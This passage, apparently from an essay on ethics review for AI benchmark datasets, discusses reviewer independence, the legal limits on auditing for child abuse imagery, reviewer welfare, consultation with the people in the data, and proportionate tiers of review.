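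Employers have similar incentives. In 2020, Google introduced an extra internal review for research on sensitive topics. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites at least three reported cases in which the company told researchers to "strike a more positive tone" and remove references to its products. University boards have also faced criticism for trying to protect their institutions from embarrassment.

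The simplest remedy is for someone other than the authors to pick the reviewer. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI funds researchers only after they convince a faculty panel that they have dealt with their project's risks to society. In a pilot with 41 submissions, 58% of submitters felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. Their answers may have been generous, since they wanted funding from the same institute. Still, a conference or funder could assign auditors to high-risk benchmarks in a similar way, and pay them the same fee whatever they find.

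If authors do hire their own reviewer, they should agree on the sample and criteria in advance, disclose the fee and report every review they commissioned. The reviewer should be free to publish a separate statement.

Outside auditors have incentives too, because a shocking discovery brings publicity. So the dataset's makers should have a chance to reply before an audit comes out, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

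### Material that auditors may not handle

The law limits who can audit datasets for child abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise who may legally do what, mainly from an American perspective.

| | May view abuse images | May use lists of their fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Generally no | Yes |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes |
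| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes |

A small university team may not be able to get a list, but it can calculate the fingerprints of its files without opening them and ask a hotline to do the matching. The Internet Watch Foundation's list has more than 3 million verified entries, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. A reviewer who comes across a suspicious image should stop, avoid copying it and report it to a hotline. The hotline's staff or the police should decide what it shows.

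Storing the images in another form may not avoid the problem. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US justice department treats data that can be converted into an abuse image as abuse material. In Britain, the regulator's guidance for online services also covers links to such images.

Recent British reforms address a related problem. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing whether their AI could produce abuse images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. A law passed this year lets the government authorise organisations to run such tests, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating. Because the scheme is meant for testing AI systems, it may not help someone who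 wants to search a dataset.

The United States has no comparable federal exemption. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that Arkansas allows some testing but that this doesn't protect testers from federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to protect companies that test their models. Limiting that protection to a company's employees and contractors would make it harder for offenders to pose as testers, but it would also exclude auditors who work without the company's permission.

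Relying on authorised bodies slows the work. At Thorn, the child safety organisation whose classifier Thiel used, engineers have to wait for feedback from such partners when a model performs badly. This delay is a reason to contact a hotline before the release date is fixed.

### Protecting the reviewers

Reading harmful material can injure people. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of exposure to abuse images, and Mai and colleagues cite researchers' welfare as one reason so few people study the subject. Review boards don't reliably protect the people who label or read the data. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops said it was unclear whether data labellers count as human subjects, and that boards don't routinely consider labellers' wellbeing.

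The best protection is to keep people from seeing material that a program can check. British border officers can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the software alerts the officer to a match without displaying the image. An audit can check for known files in the same way.

A second reader improves an audit but doubles the exposure to distressing material. Sampling reduces that exposure, besides costing less. If two people each read a sample of 600 hateful posts from a benchmark of 10,000, that makes 1,200 readings, compared with 20,000 if both read the whole benchmark.

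Readers should know what they will see before they agree, and be able to stop without losing pay. They also need short sessions and access to counselling. HABIT's participants rested for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of work because of the headset they wore, and a similar schedule would suit people who read threats. Blurred or grey images may be less upsetting, but they hide details, so the team should measure recall with planted items blurred in the same way.

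### People whom the data describe

The Ada Lovelace Institute links the Pima Indian Diabetes Dataset, a long-used benchmark, to the colonial exploitation of indigenous people. A diabetes specialist could check every number in it without learning whether Pima people object to its use. For social science research involving indigenous groups, Canada requires researchers to engage with the community and has rules about the community's ownership of the data.

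SAIL, a Welsh databank with about 30 billion records, includes members of the public alongside clinicians and public health staff on the panel that reviews access requests. The panel considers whether a project serves the public as well as whether it could reveal someone's identity. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask abuse survivors about cleaning that removes most, but not all, abuse images from a dataset. Even if 99.9% of the images are removed, which an engineer may see as a success, a survivor may care most about whether her own image is among the rest.

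A few participants can't consent for everyone in the data, and they may disagree with each other. Inviting them is pointless if nobody listens to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute says they need fair pay and real influence, and found that strict confidentiality agreements can discourage people from taking part. Participants should join while the team is writing its criteria, when an objection can still change the dataset.

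### What experts are needed for

Programs can apply written rules to every item, and current AI models can judge many borderline cases. An expert's time is therefore better spent deciding what the rules should be and working on questions that need information from outside the files.

In the United States, whether a fully synthetic image is illegal can depend on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that nobody can determine this from the image alone. Identifiability can also be hard to judge. A tattoo or skin mark may identify someone whose face is hidden, and existing guidance doesn't specify how close a likeness must be to count as identifying. A lawyer and a forensic specialist could give reviewers usable instructions for handling these uncertainties.

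Purpose and consent need similar judgement. The same portraits may be acceptable in a test of face-blurring software and objectionable in a test of whether a model can guess people's sexual orientation. Someone with experience of consent forms can tell whether consent to a laboratory study also covers public release of the data. In a dataset that tests dangerous knowledge, a specialist can recognise the one question that would save an attacker months of work.

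Experts may also notice a harm that nobody listed. In the rental benchmark, an adviser on domestic violence might realise that a post about moving house could reveal the writer's new location to a violent former partner. The post may contain no name, insult or address, so a reviewer using the team's original criteria would have no reason to flag it.

An AI model might think of this too. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes an AI tool that helps researchers prepare for ethics review. Its author, who heads an Austrian research organisation's ethics committee, does not claim that AI could take over the committee's work. Models have improved a lot since then, so a team should test an expert and a current model on the same planted problems to see what the expert adds. Even if the model does better, someone still has to contact the people in the data, settle disputes such as the one over the letting agent,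 and take responsibility for the decision to publish.

### The case for a lighter review

Many benchmarks probably harm nobody, and a demanding audit of every one would waste much effort. It would be hardest on small teams and on researchers in countries with few working boards. Tanzania has 17 registered health research committees, but fewer than ten consistently operate at full capacity, according to Haule and colleagues. Some committees rely on submission fees, so more reviews would cost researchers more.

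Strict review can also stop useful work. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites documented cases of researchers abandoning projects because of delays. In *Knowledge, Attitude and Perception of Research Ethics and Research Ethics Committees*, a survey of trainee neuroscience doctors in Pakistan, 44.5% thought that committee review might impede research. Fewer than a third knew what the committees do, so some of this concern may rest on misunderstanding. But strict review does harm when it prevents anyone from building a safety test for a neglected language. *EthicAlly* also cites critics who say that compulsory review turns ethical thinking into a tick-box exercise.

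These are good arguments against giving every benchmark the same audit. They are weaker against matching the effort to the possible harm, as some universities already do when they let one or two committee members approve low-risk projects. For benchmarks, the levels could look like this:

| Benchmark | Who should be involved | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems that the team wrote | The makers, using automated scans | A few hours |
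| Questions about everyday culture | The makers and readers from each country covered | A few days |
| Public posts about health | An outsider to draw the sample and plant items, and patients to help write the criteria | One or two weeks |
| Explicit images or dangerous knowledge | Authorised bodies or vetted specialists, and an outside auditor who can stop the release | Weeks or months |

Authors would have an incentive to choose the lowest level. Conferences could instead assign the level based on authors' answers to factual questions, such as whether the data show real people or come from a health forum, and check a random sample of those answers. They could also pay for outside help when a team has no working ethics board nearby. Outside reviewers should be careful about imposing their own norms, and NeurIPS already asks its ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on cultural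 context. If nobody can pay for the audit that a sensitive benchmark needs, the team can share the benchmark with a few vetted researchers and postpone the public release.
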